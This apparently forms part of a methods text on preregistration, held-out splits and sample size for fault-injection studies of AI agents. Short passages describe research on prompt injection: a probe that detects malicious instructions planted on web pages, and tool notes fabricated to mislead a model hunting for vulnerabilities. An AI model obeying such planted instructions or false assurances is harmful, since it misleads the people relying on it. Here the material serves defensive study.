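Rai (2026) followed most of this order in *Beyond Plain MCP*, which studied how agents should access large collections of tools and did not inject faults. The study compared agents that call tools one at a time with agents that write a short script to call several. It also tested whether it helps if a small model, the router, first picks the tools the agent sees. Rai wrote the first part of the protocol after some pilot runs and labelled everything produced under it exploratory. Before running any of the planned tests, Rai recorded a second protocol and froze the configuration with a version-control tag. Three agents then ran 119 test tasks in five configurations, for a total of 1,785 runs. One run failed because the router returned a malformed reply. Rai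 repeated it once and kept the original record, as the protocol already specified.

### Splitting by family

If a held-out task is a near copy of a development task, it tends to repeat whatever was odd about the original. A pattern that arose from the quirks of one template will then appear to replicate on the template's other tasks. To prevent this, researchers should assign each family of related tasks entirely to either the development set or the held-out set, where a family is all the tasks built from the same template, record or incident.

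The assignment rule must not depend on outcomes, and ideally nobody can adjust it. Chakraborty (2026), in *Folding Pooled Usage Examples into the Tool Index Lowers Retrieval*, measured how well a search engine finds the tools an agent needs, and assigned each tool to a development half or a test half by hashing its name. A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, so anyone with the list of names and the hash function can reproduce the split.

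Some queries needed tools from both halves. On one catalog of 3,180 tools, Chakraborty dropped 85 such queries, plus 80 that mixed two groups of tools the study was designed to compare. Together, the two rules removed more than a fifth of the queries, leaving 254 for development and 310 for testing. Dropping queries that straddle the halves keeps the halves separate, but it also leaves fewer complicated requests in the sample. If the halves are equal, a query that needs one tool never straddles them, a query that needs two does so half the time, and a query that needs three does so 75% of the time.

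The alternative is to keep linked tasks together, but the links can form long chains. If task 1 shares a tool with task 2, and task 2 shares another with task 3, all three have to go on the same side of the split. In a benchmark where most tasks use the same few tools, nearly every task would be in one family. The tasks that Kraishan drew on have this problem, since many combine two simulated environments.

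With few families, a plain hash can also put most of the booking tasks on one side of the split. Researchers can avoid this by sorting the families within each subgroup by hash and assigning them alternately to the two sides. They should choose the hash once and record it, because trying several splits and keeping the most convenient one reintroduces the kind of choice the hash was meant to remove.

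Rai's study shows what happens when tasks are not split by family. The 119 test tasks came from only 21 templates, and the development tasks appear to come from the same templates with different random values. Rai had registered an analysis that treated the tasks as independent, and 6 of its 12 comparisons were significant after Holm's correction. When a later analysis resampled whole families, two of those six were no longer significant. Both concerned the benefit of scripts over single calls when a router had already chosen the tools. The study measured benefit with a utility score that rewards success and subtracts a penalty for text processed and time taken.

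| Agent | Gain from scripts | Corrected p, tasks independent | Corrected p, families resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.268 | 0.0012 | 0.042 |
| Gemma | +0.133 | 0.0084 | 0.43 |
| Nemotron | +0.385 | 0.0048 | 0.69 |

Rai rightly considers the second analysis more defensible and words the conclusions accordingly. Nemotron had the largest gain, but that gain varied so much between templates that the result is uncertain. The last column therefore doesn't show that only Qwen benefits.

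One difference between agents did recur in the same study. When agents write scripts, it helps to tell them what each tool returns. On the development tasks, removing these hints hurt Gemma and Nemotron but hardly affected Qwen. On the test tasks, removing them lowered success by 22.7 points for Gemma, 39.5 for Nemotron and 1.7 for Qwen. By Altman and Bland's method, Qwen's loss differs from each of the other two by more than three standard errors. This is good evidence that the pattern holds for new tasks from these templates, but much weaker evidence about other templates, because the test sample apparently contained none.

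### How different the held-out tasks should be

The wider the claim, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the development tasks. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main principle for agent benchmarks and distinguishes four levels of generality. It reviews 33 benchmarks and counts a hold-out as suitable if it existed or if the developers said they intended to create one. The last column of the table adapts the four levels to claims about faults.

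| What the claim covers | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable hold-out | Example in a fault-injection study |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of task under fixed conditions | New samples of the same kind | 1 of 2 | File tasks from the same templates with new values |
| One kind of task under changing conditions | Samples that differ in likely ways | 4 of 10 | The same file jobs after the tools' interface changes |
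| Any task in a domain | New tasks | 3 of 18 | File jobs unlike any in the development templates |
| Any domain | New domains | 0 of 3 | Jobs in a domain that development did not include |

Seventeen of the 33 had no hold-out and no stated plan for one. Kapoor and colleagues show the consequence with STeP, an agent that once led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. For instance, the agent reached a user's profile on a copy of Reddit by adding a set ending to the web address. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the score of 35.8% is weak evidence of how the agent would do on an unfamiliar site.

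Subgroup claims are often worded more broadly than the tasks behind them justify. "The fault hurts file tasks more than booking tasks" is a claim about two domains, so testing it requires new task families from both. New values in old templates would support only the narrower claim that the pattern holds for those templates.

If researchers test only on very different tasks and the pattern fails, they can't tell whether the original result was luck or a real pattern with a narrow scope. When possible, they should also hold out some new tasks from the old templates, while registering the new families as the main test. A pattern that holds in the old templates but not in the new families is probably real but limited to those templates.

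### How a held-out sample leaks

The held-out sample stops being held out once its results influence the study. This usually happens without bad faith. A researcher might run a few held-out tasks to check that the injector works, notice that agents recover too easily on the booking tasks, and move the fault to an earlier step. The change may be an improvement, but the researcher has now used those tasks to design the test.

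The damage from seeing test data early depends on how much the researchers saw and what they changed afterwards. Rai ran one test task once, to check that the services were up, and disclosed it. One run out of 1,785 can hardly matter. Chakraborty's case is more serious because earlier versions of the work had already used the test queries. Chakraborty chose the main settings on development tools and did not change them after the final scoring run, but acknowledges that the test sets had been seen before. Chakraborty planned only two analyses before that run and presents every other comparison as descriptive.

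Replacing tasks after seeing the results is another common leak. Suppose a fault makes 4 of 40 file tasks and 4 of 40 booking tasks fail, so there is no interaction. The researchers expected booking tasks to hold up better, so they inspect the four booking failures. They judge the instructions for three of them ambiguous and replace those tasks with ones that the fault doesn't affect. The booking effect falls from 10 points to 2.5, and a 7.5-point interaction appears. The three tasks may have been ambiguous, but some of the file tasks probably were too, and nobody checked. Researchers should check tasks for ambiguity before any agent runs them, or apply the same check to all 80 without knowing the results.

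Testing repeatedly as data comes in also raises the false positive rate. If there is no real interaction, researchers who test after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as the result is significant get a false positive 14% of the time instead of 5%. With ten tests, the rate is 19%. It rises further if they also revise the hypothesis or the scorer between tests, since each revision adds another chance of a false positive.

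Software can prevent some of these leaks. In the studies reported in *Patching the Protocol* (Chen, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a language model proposed rules for tasks such as production scheduling, and a program tested the rules on held-out cases. Separate code built those cases, a counter limited each rule to one evaluation, and a further test confirmed that the evaluation code could not read the answers. A fault-injection study could use a similar counter to block a second run of any held-out task.

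### Using fresh samples or a reusable holdout

When researchers have already looked at a held-out sample, the simplest way to test a new idea is to use another sample. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) divided 916 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable and a repaired version, into four non-overlapping sets. They asked language models to find security flaws and gave them notes from a program-analysis tool. Some notes were fabricated, similar to a fault that returns a plausible wrong value.

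On the first set, the best instruction told the model to treat the tool's assurances as claims to verify. It seemed to help by 18 points, but the benefit did not recur on held-out data. Liu and Gao then specified a test of another remedy, which checks each note in a separate call and shows the model which ones were refuted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points (p = 0.002). A second model gained about half as much, but that gain was not significant. Without unseen pairs, they would have had to test the second remedy on data that had already influenced their thinking.

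*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to consult the same held-out data many times. The researchers never see the held-out data directly. They send each question to a program, which computes the answer on both the development sample and the held-out sample. If the two answers are close, the program returns the development answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. Each such disagreement uses part of a fixed budget, and the researchers have to stop when it runs out.

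The noise makes results less precise, because it must be large enough to hide the contribution of any single record. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the method on simulated data with 10,000 records in each half, where one record barely changes an average. In the invented example, with 40 tasks per subgroup, one more harmed task changes the interaction by 2.5 points. Noise several times that size would obscure an interaction of 10 or 15 points. The method suits large datasets that many people will query for years, but for most fault-injection studies it is easier to write new tasks.

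### What the registration must fix

A registration should settle every decision that could change the result. The table shows a short example for the invented finding that a fault harms file tasks more than booking tasks. The numbers in the table are also invented, and a real study would use a power calculation to choose the number of runs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A plausible wrong value raises the error rate by more on file tasks than on booking tasks. |
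| Development history | The interaction was 15 points on 80 tasks, the largest of 12 subgroup differences examined. The team tried three versions of the injector and two of the scorer. |
| Subgroups | The reference solution of a file task calls only file tools, and that of a booking task calls only booking tools. |
| Tasks | The attached list has 400 tasks, one from each of 200 file families and 200 booking families. None of these families supplied a development task. |
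| Agent | The attached configuration gives the exact model version, prompts, tool descriptions, temperature and limit of 40 steps. |
| Fault | The injector, at a stated version of the code, raises the first number a tool returns by 40%, once per run. |
| Scorer | A program, at a stated version, compares the final state and the agent's answer with the reference solution. |
| Number of runs | Each task gets three clean and three faulted runs, 2,400 in total, in random order within one week. |
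| Faults that never fire | The main analysis keeps every run. A second analysis keeps only the tasks in which all three clean runs received a number from a tool. |
| Failed runs | A run that reaches the step limit counts as an error. If the provider's service fails, the team repeats the run once and keeps both records. A second failure counts as an error. |
| Clustering unit | The analysis resamples whole task families 10,000 times to obtain a 95% interval. |
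| Stopping rule | Nobody computes an error rate until all 2,400 runs have finished. |
| Decision rule | The pattern replicates if the whole interval lies above zero. Any difference is too small to matter if the whole interval lies below 10 points. If neither holds, the result is inconclusive. |

The hypothesis has to name one interaction and its direction. If it were "the fault affects file and booking tasks differently", a reversal would count as a success, and if it were "some domains are more vulnerable", the researchers could pick the domains afterwards. They can register any other analyses as exploratory.

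The subgroup definitions depend on the reference solution, which exists before any agent runs, so the fault can't change a task's subgroup. The second analysis of faults that never fire uses the clean runs for the same reason.

Vaccaro recommends recording the model's exact version, the version of the provider's interface and the dates of access, because providers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. For models with public weights, the registration should identify the exact file and its quantisation level. It should also include the prompts word for word, since small changes in wording can alter the results.

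Doing the clean and faulted runs in random order within a week helps keep a change at the provider from affecting one condition more than the other. Random order also helps when earlier runs affect later ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post, so tasks that involve posting fail more often when they run one after another. If all the faulted runs came last, failures caused by the limit could be mistaken for an effect of the fault.

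The development history matters because researchers may have tried several versions and registered the one that happened to show the pattern. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. A reader who learns that a 15-point difference was the largest of 12 will expect a smaller one in the second study.

Researchers can also register choices that depend on later results, as long as they set the rule first. Vaccaro's examples include switching to harder items from a backup set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. A similar rule, such as switching to a milder fault if fewer than a fifth of the pilot runs recover, could have saved Sachin Gupta's test of recovery advice. Even clean pilot runs should not use the held-out tasks, because the clean results are half of the comparison.

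### Changing the plan after registration

Plans often fail once researchers start running the software. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) disclosed five deviations from their plan in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. They were testing whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect malicious instructions on a web page. The probe scored 0.998, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

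The researchers deviated from the plan's default injection rate of 25%. To get more out of 80 recorded tasks, they put one malicious instruction into every task. They also could not use two of the planned outcomes. One was how the agent's later actions drift after an attack, but their set-up replaced every action with the correct one, so the drift was always zero. The other depended on a parser so strict that the success rate was 0.5%.

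The other two deviations were new analyses that Li and colleagues added because the 0.998 looked too good. In one, they replaced the malicious banner with a banner of scrambled letters in the same place, and the probe could not clearly tell the two apart. It may have learned to notice banners rather than malicious instructions. This analysis undermines the headline result, so readers would have been worse off if the registration had forbidden it. But Li and colleagues ran it on the same 20 test tasks that had prompted it, and they rightly call it exploratory and say that a confirmatory test would need a fresh split. They also list a variant they tried and discarded. They fixed their decision rules before reporting the results of these controls, which is a weaker safeguard than fixing them before seeing the results.

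Chen and colleagues classify such changes by the kind of defect being repaired and by whether data collection had started. The first two columns of the table describe their three cases, and the last column gives equivalents for fault injection.

| Kind of defect | Their case | How it shows | Equivalent in a fault-injection study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The program crashed on the 38th pair of cases, because a rule for redrawing unsolvable cases covered only the training case in each pair. | A crash | The injector crashes when a tool returns an empty reply. |
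| Feasibility | A budget of 50 could not cover minimum payments of 60, so no proposal could pass. | Results at an extreme, such as universal failure | The fault blocks three attempts and a safety rule allows only three. |
| Correctness | Scoring one proposal altered the data for the next, so all proposals got the same score. | Often no sign at all | A run gets credit for a file that the previous run left behind. |

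The researchers found the second and third defects in trial runs before collecting any data, so they could repair the design and discard the trials. They kept the 37 pairs completed before the crash because they could check that each would have passed the corrected rule. They published the check so that others can repeat it, which is much better than just assuring readers that the repair made no difference.

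Their protocols forbid any change to the hypotheses, thresholds or scoring after data collection begins. They argue that a scoring error may have affected every run without leaving a trace. This ban seems too strict for a fault-injection study with complete logs, where researchers can rescore every run. They could report the registered scorer's result first and the corrected result beside it, so readers see how much the correction changes the findings. If the two results differ on the interaction, the study hasn't settled the question.

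The classification comes from three repairs in one research programme, judged by the people who made them, so other kinds of defect probably exist. It also doesn't limit what can replace the faulty part. Chen and colleagues raised the budget from 50 to 100, although a budget of 60 or more would have made the task possible, and they acknowledge that choosing 100 was a judgement call.

### Registration when runs are cheap

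Registration seems to offer little protection when a researcher can run the experiment in secret, see that it works and then register it. Vaccaro attributes a version of this objection to Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), who doubt that registration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A clinical trial, by contrast, costs too much to run twice.

Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary when runs are easy to repeat, because researchers can keep trying versions until one works. She points out that medical researchers now register reviews of published studies, even though anyone can easily reanalyse those studies. This is a fair answer to the claim that registration is pointless, but registration doesn't stop researchers from secretly running a study before they register it.

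A public timestamp proves that the plan existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the held-out tasks were unused at the time. Full logs provide better evidence of that, because a reader can check the time of every run and look for gaps in the numbering. Deleting inconvenient runs would then mean falsifying a record, which fewer people will do than fail to mention a pilot. Still, a log can't show runs made from another account. It is safer if a colleague outside the team writes or keeps the held-out tasks and releases them only after the registration is public.

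Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose preventing p-hacking by having researchers register an experiment for a model that doesn't exist yet, then run it on the first eligible model released afterwards. Researchers have to define eligibility precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. They should also decide in advance when to reject a model, for example if more than half of its outputs are invalid.

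Thomas and colleagues tested this on two labelling tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and in the other, they judged which of two days' food logs had fewer calories. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for false effects. When a combination produced one, they checked whether it did so again on the next model released.

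| Task | False effects that could be checked | Failed to recur on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Calorie comparison | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. A researcher who registered on a random day in the period they studied would have waited a median of 10.3 days for an eligible model. Six of the seven false effects in the preceding model did not recur.

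Some false effects still recurred, partly because the threshold was low. In the calorie task, a false effect meant that a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 comparisons. A model that guessed at random would do so about 31% of the time, so chance alone could account for the 27% that recurred.

In a fault-injection study, a new model is also a new subject, which makes a failed replication hard to interpret. Zhang and Guo's pattern almost disappeared in an eleventh model, and nobody can say whether the pattern was luck or that model was different. Researchers who want to know about a particular model need to test that model. They could register a main test of the original model and a second test of the next eligible release, both on the held-out tasks. The second test would probably expose the problem if someone had secretly tuned the study to the original model. Agent runs may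 behave differently from the labelling tasks, so the 73% figures are only a rough guide.

### Why pooling the samples brings the selection back

Combining the development sample with the held-out sample tends to overstate a subgroup pattern, since the pattern was chosen for testing because it appeared in the development data. The held-out data reduce this bias but don't remove it. Combining the samples is tempting when the held-out result is in the expected direction but not significant, because more data usually give a better estimate.

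In the earlier example, where the true interaction is 5 points and the standard error is 7, development estimates that reach significance average about 17 points. Held-out estimates average 5, so pooling such a development estimate with an equally large held-out sample gives 11 points on average. That is more than twice the true value, and it is significant with the pooled standard error of 4.9. Even if the held-out sample were four times as large as the development sample, the pooled estimate would average 7.4 points.

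If there is no interaction, the held-out sample alone will give a significant result in the predicted direction 2.5% of the time. But if the development result was significant by luck and the researchers test the pooled data as if both samples were new, they will get a significant result about a third of the time. The combined p-value that Zhang and Guo reported for their old and new cells has this weakness.

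Two held-out samples can be pooled, provided that neither suggested the hypothesis. Rai's central hypothesis was that adding a router to script-writing agents would help, and the results on the first 119 test tasks were inconclusive. Rai then wrote an extension to the protocol, ran 119 more tasks and reported the new sample both alone and pooled with the first, leaving out the development results. Because the decision to continue depended on the first result, Rai was in effect testing the data twice, which raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%. This didn't affect the conclusion, since none of the three agents showed a significant effect in the pooled data.

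## How large the held-out sample must be and how to read its result

A held-out sample the same size as the development sample is usually too small to test a subgroup pattern. Suppose the development estimate just reached significance, at p = 0.05, and equals the true interaction. The true value is then 1.96 standard errors from zero, exactly on the threshold. A held-out sample of equal size has the same standard error, and its estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it, so it reaches significance only about half the time.

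Even that is optimistic, because an estimate that drew attention by being significant is probably too large. In *How large should the next study be?*, van Zwet and Goodman (2022) used the results of more than 40,000 medical trials to estimate how large true effects tend to be relative to their standard errors. By their estimate, an exact repeat of a trial that ended with p = 0.05 would have a 29% chance of a significant result in the same direction, and a repeat of one with p = 0.005 would have a 50% chance. Nobody has a comparable collection for agents. Subgroup patterns may well replicate less often than these trials' results, because researchers often find such patterns by searching, whereas the trials were judged on their main outcomes.

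### Why the development estimate is a poor guide to size

Researchers often calculate the second sample's size from the first sample's estimate. If z is the development estimate divided by its standard error, the second sample has to be

(1.96 + 0.84)² / z²

times as large to have 80% power, according to the standard formula in *The assessment of replicability using the sum of p-values*. This assumes that the estimate is correct. Some replication projects first reduce it by 25% or 50% to allow for exaggeration. The table compares these approaches with van Zwet and Goodman's, which replaces the single assumed effect with the range of effects in medical trials.

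| Assumed true effect | Size of second sample if p was 0.05 | Size if p was 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the estimate | 2.0 times the first | 1.0 times |
| 75% of the estimate | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% of the estimate | 8.2 times | 4.0 times |
| As variable as in medical trials | 16.3 times | 3.6 times |

According to the textbook chapter *Replication Studies*, the 2015 psychology project that Vaccaro cites based its sample sizes on the effects observed in the original studies. This gave an estimated 92% power, so about 89 of the 97 significant findings should have recurred if the original estimates were accurate, but only 35 did. A later project, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, aimed for 90% power to detect two thirds of each original effect. Its samples were on average 3.5 times as large as the originals.

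Shrinking the estimated effect helps, but the calculated sample size still depends on chance in the first sample. In *The 90x75x50 heuristic* (2016), Simonsohn simulated an original study with 50 people per group and 50% power, then sized the replication for 90% power to detect 75% of the observed effect. The recommended size averaged 133 per group, with a standard deviation of 50, although the true effect never changed. If a development sample overestimates the effect by chance, researchers will plan a smaller replication than they need.

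It is better to base the held-out sample size on the smallest interaction that would matter to the claim (the smallest effect of interest) than on the development estimate. Suppose researchers would protect file tools before booking tools only if the fault does at least 10 points more damage to file tasks than to booking tasks. They should then plan to detect a 10-point difference, whether the development estimate was 12 or 25.

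### How many pairs an interaction needs

Each clean-faulted pair gets a harm score of 1 if the task went from right to wrong, −1 if it went from wrong to right, and 0 if both runs ended the same way. If p is the share of discordant pairs (those with a nonzero score), the scores have a variance of about p, and their mean over n pairs has a variance of about p/n. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the same approximation to compare versions of a video question-answering system.

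An interaction between two kinds of task is the difference between two such averages from separate tasks, so the variances add. With n pairs in each subgroup and a similar discordant share in both,

standard error of the interaction = √(2p/n)

For 80% of estimates to clear the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the true interaction has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting the interaction I equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

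pairs per subgroup = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p / I²

With 30% discordant pairs and an interaction of 10 points, the required sample is 2 × 7.85 × 0.30 / 0.10², or 471 pairs in each subgroup. The next table shows how quickly this number rises for smaller interactions.

| Discordant pairs | Interaction of 17 points | Interaction of 10 points | Interaction of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 109 per subgroup | 314 | 1,256 |
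| 30% | 163 | 471 | 1,884 |
| 40% | 218 | 628 | 2,512 |

These figures assume independent pairs and subgroups of equal size. If three quarters of the tasks are file tasks, the required number of pairs rises by a third, because the smaller subgroup limits the precision. Raising the power from 80% to 90% also takes about a third more pairs.

The same formula gives the smallest interaction that an existing sample could detect with a given power. The invented development sample had 40 pairs in each subgroup and 30% discordant pairs, so it had 80% power only for an interaction of 34 points or more, and its estimate was 15 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* calls this limit the minimum detectable effect and notes that smaller effects can still be detected but are missed more often.

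The formula slightly overestimates the number of pairs needed when a fault has a large effect, because the exact variance is p minus the square of the effect. For the 15-point difference in the invented example, the approximation gives about 209 pairs per subgroup and the exact calculation about 184. For most planning, uncertainty about p matters more than this gap.

Pairing is worth the effort because it reduces the number of runs needed. In the invented example, the researchers would need about 1.7 times as many runs if they ran the clean and faulted conditions on different tasks. For 40 comparisons between models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the unpaired calculation required 1.3 to 5.4 times as many items as the paired one, with a median of 2.15.

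Researchers have to guess the discordant share before they run the held-out tasks. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language research, predicted how often two models would agree from their accuracy on earlier tests. For a fault-injection study, the development sample is a reasonable source for the guess. Nobody picked the pattern for its discordant share, so the share is less inflated than the interaction, but it is still noisy. A share of 30% in 80 pairs has a standard error of 5 points, so anything from 20% to 40% is plausible, and the 10-point case could need from 314 to 628 pairs per subgroup.

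Researchers can also correct the guess partway through the study. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes how a clinical trial can re-estimate the share of discordant pairs without unblinding the results. In a fault-injection study, a program could count how many of the first 200 pairs ended differently and report only that number, without the direction or the subgroup. The count limits how large the fault's overall effect can be, but it doesn't show which kind of task suffered more. Researchers have to include the review and the rule for enlarging the sample in the registration.

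### Why interactions need so many more pairs than overall effects

A sample large enough to detect a fault's overall effect is usually far too small to detect a difference in that effect between subgroups. With N pairs, the overall effect has a standard error of √(p/N). To estimate the difference between subgroups (the interaction), researchers split the pairs into two halves and subtract one half's effect from the other's. Each half's effect has a standard error of √(2p/N), so the difference has a standard error of 2√(p/N), twice that of the overall effect. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many pairs as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

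Interactions are also usually smaller than overall effects. If the fault adds 25 points to the error rate on file tasks and 15 on booking tasks, the overall effect is 20 points and the interaction is 10. Detecting an effect half as large multiplies the number of pairs needed by four again, so the interaction needs 16 times as many pairs as the overall effect.

| What the study has to detect | Pairs in all, with 30% discordant |
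|---|---|
| Overall effect of 20 points | 59 |
| Interaction of 20 points | 236 |
| Interaction of 10 points | 942 |

The factor of 16 comes from *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), which also explains when it doesn't hold. If the two subgroup effects are 30 and 10 points, the interaction is as large as the overall effect, and the factor is 4. If they are 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the overall effect, and estimating either takes the same number of pairs. An interaction half the size of the overall effect is a sensible default for a treatment that works similarly across tasks, but a fault can be harmless to some kinds of task, as a corrupted number is to tasks that never read a number.

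A sample with 80% power to detect the overall effect has only 10% power to detect an interaction half that size, so a study with that sample would miss a real interaction of that size about 90% of the time.

Researchers often test for an interaction when they extend an earlier study. For example, after finding that a fault harms file tasks, they may ask whether it harms booking tasks less. Data Colada, a methods blog by Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, works out the sample size this takes in ordinary experiments. If the first study had 100 people and the researchers expect the effect to be 70% smaller in the new condition, the second study needs 800 people for the same power. A fault-injection study in the same situation needs eight times as many pairs of runs as the first.

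### From pairs to tasks

The 942 pairs for a 10-point interaction would have to be independent, but researchers usually run several pairs on each task. Suppose they run eight, perhaps with four models and two repetitions, and differences on the same task have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is then 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the study needs 942 × 2.4, or about 2,260 pairs, on about 283 tasks.

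| Pairs per task | Design effect | Pairs in all | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 942 | 942 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1,130 | 566 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1,507 | 377 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 2,261 | 283 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 3,768 | 236 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 189 |

A benchmark with fewer than 189 suitable tasks is therefore too small for this test, no matter how many times the agents repeat each task. With 283 tasks and eight pairs per task, the study takes about 4,500 runs, more than twice Kraishan's 1,920. These would cost between $2,300 and $4,500 at the 50 cents to a dollar per run that Odmark and colleagues paid. For many teams, writing 283 suitable tasks will be harder than paying for the runs.

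The invented registration for file and booking tasks has 400 tasks, with three pairs per task. If the correlation is 0.2, this gives 76% power to detect a 10-point interaction, slightly below the usual target of 80%. Adding 40 tasks would reach that target.

The held-out sample must be larger if some faults don't fire. In Kraishan's study, a missing tool took effect in 71% of runs. If the main analysis keeps every pair and the fault does nothing in the other 29%, an interaction of 10 points shrinks to 7.1. Detecting it then takes nearly twice as many pairs, or somewhat fewer if pairs without a working fault are discordant less often. If the analysis instead drops those pairs, and whole tasks are lost as a result, researchers have to start with about 399 tasks to keep 283.

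Most of the studies described so far have far fewer tasks than this. With 24 tasks, as in Kraishan's suite, and the same assumptions, a comparison between two kinds of task has 80% power only for interactions of at least 34 points. Thirty tasks would lower the limit to 31 points. Kraishan also has 288 eligible tasks left over, just above the 283 needed, but probably too few of them clearly belong to one kind. The calculation requires two equal groups of about 142, and many of the leftover tasks combine environments.

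### When the benchmark has too few tasks

The most direct solution is to write more tasks, preferably from new templates. Writing a task includes checking that a correct solution exists and that the scorer accepts it.

Researchers need many fewer tasks when they can compare faults within tasks. To test whether a wrong value does more damage than a timeout, they can run each task with both faults. The clean runs cancel out, so researchers can pair the faulted runs and estimate one average difference instead of the difference between two averages. If 30% of these pairs are discordant, detecting a 10-point difference takes 236 pairs instead of 942. With eight pairs per task and a correlation of 0.2, that requires 71 tasks. The correlation may well be higher, so researchers should estimate it from the development sample. This design can't show whether file tasks are more vulnerable than booking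 tasks, because no task is both.

A study can also test a less specific claim. *Qistas* (2026), a registered protocol for measuring the fairness of language models, tests each type of unfairness on all domains together. Each domain has only 30 to 40 pairs, so the protocol specifies intervals for individual domains but no significance tests. A fault-injection study could likewise test the overall effect on the held-out tasks and describe the domains without drawing conclusions about their differences. With the same clustering, detecting an overall effect of 20 points takes only 18 tasks, so even a small benchmark can support this claim.

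A slightly larger sample may still be too small to support the original claim. Qistas raised its test of unequal refusals from 30 pairs to 50 because 30 could reveal only a very large imbalance. Even with 50, the test can reliably detect a three-to-one imbalance only if about 30 of the pairs (60%) are discordant, meaning that only one member of the pair is refused.

If none of these options suits the claim, the researchers should report the pattern as exploratory. This is more honest than running an underpowered test and treating its likely failure as a refutation. They can publish the estimate, its interval and the number of tasks a proper test would need, which gives another team a starting point. The Qistas software automatically labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample", so nobody can decide after seeing an interesting result that 20 pairs are enough.

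### Three verdicts

The invented registration sets the smallest effect of interest at 10 points, and its decision rule has three possible outcomes. A 95% interval entirely above zero supports the pattern, an interval entirely below 10 rules out an interaction large enough to matter, and an interval containing both zero and 10 is inconclusive.

| Held-out estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Verdict |
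|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 5 | 2.2 to 21.8 | Supported |
| 4 points | 5 | −5.8 to 13.8 | Inconclusive |
| 4 points | 2.5 | −0.9 to 8.9 | 10 points or more ruled out |
| 5 points | 2 | 1.1 to 8.9 | Direction supported, but 10 points or more ruled out |

Both estimates are 4 points and neither is significant, but they justify different conclusions. With a standard error of 5, the true interaction could easily be 12 points or slightly negative. With a standard error of 2.5, it could still be zero or 6 points, but 10 is too large to fit the data. Halving the standard error in this way takes four times as many tasks.

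The last row shows that a very precise study can satisfy both rules at once. The fault probably harms file tasks more, but not by enough to affect anyone's decision. A registration should specify the wording for this case, or the researchers may call the same result a success or a failure, whichever they prefer.

A "supported" verdict also leaves the size of the difference uncertain. The 12-point estimate is credible evidence of a difference in the predicted direction, but its interval begins at 2.2 points, so the difference may be too small to matter. A team whose claim requires a difference of at least 10 points would have to register a stricter rule, with the whole interval above 10. Meeting that rule requires a much larger sample unless the true interaction is well above 10 points.

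A study designed with 80% power for a 10-point interaction has a standard error of about 3.6 points. It supports the pattern if the estimate is above 7.0 and rules out a 10-point interaction if the estimate is below 3.0. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

| True interaction | Supported | Inconclusive | 10 points or more ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 17.5% | 80% |
| 5 points | 29% | 42% | 29% |
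| 10 points | 80% | 17.5% | 2.5% |

A sample large enough to detect a 10-point interaction is also large enough to rule one out when there is no interaction. If the true interaction is 5 points, the most likely result is inconclusive, and the other two verdicts are equally likely. A larger sample can reduce the chance of an inconclusive result in a way that rewording the verdicts cannot.

### Why a non-significant result refutes nothing by itself

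*Replication Studies* lists three possible explanations when a close repeat finds no significant effect: the new sample was too small, the pattern in the development sample was due to chance, or the researchers changed something they thought unimportant. With a standard error of 5 points, a test misses a true 10-point interaction 48% of the time, so one non-significant result is weak evidence that the interaction doesn't exist.

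Kraishan's side experiment, which added an instruction to check every result, produced a null result of this kind. The instruction's effect on noticing did not differ significantly between loud and quiet faults (z = −1.35, p = 0.176). An estimate 1.35 standard errors from zero is compatible with a true difference nearly 2.5 times as large, and also with a smaller one in the opposite direction. Kraishan carefully describes the result as an interaction that does not reach significance. To conclude that the instruction works equally well for both kinds of fault, a reader would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters.

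The lack of a significant difference between the development and held-out estimates doesn't show that the subgroup pattern replicated. Altman and Bland's calculation for comparing subgroups can test this difference. Suppose the development sample gave 17 points with a standard error of 7, and the held-out sample gave 4 with a standard error of 5. The difference is 13 points, its standard error is √(7² + 5²) = 8.6, and p is about 0.13, so the two estimates don't clearly differ.

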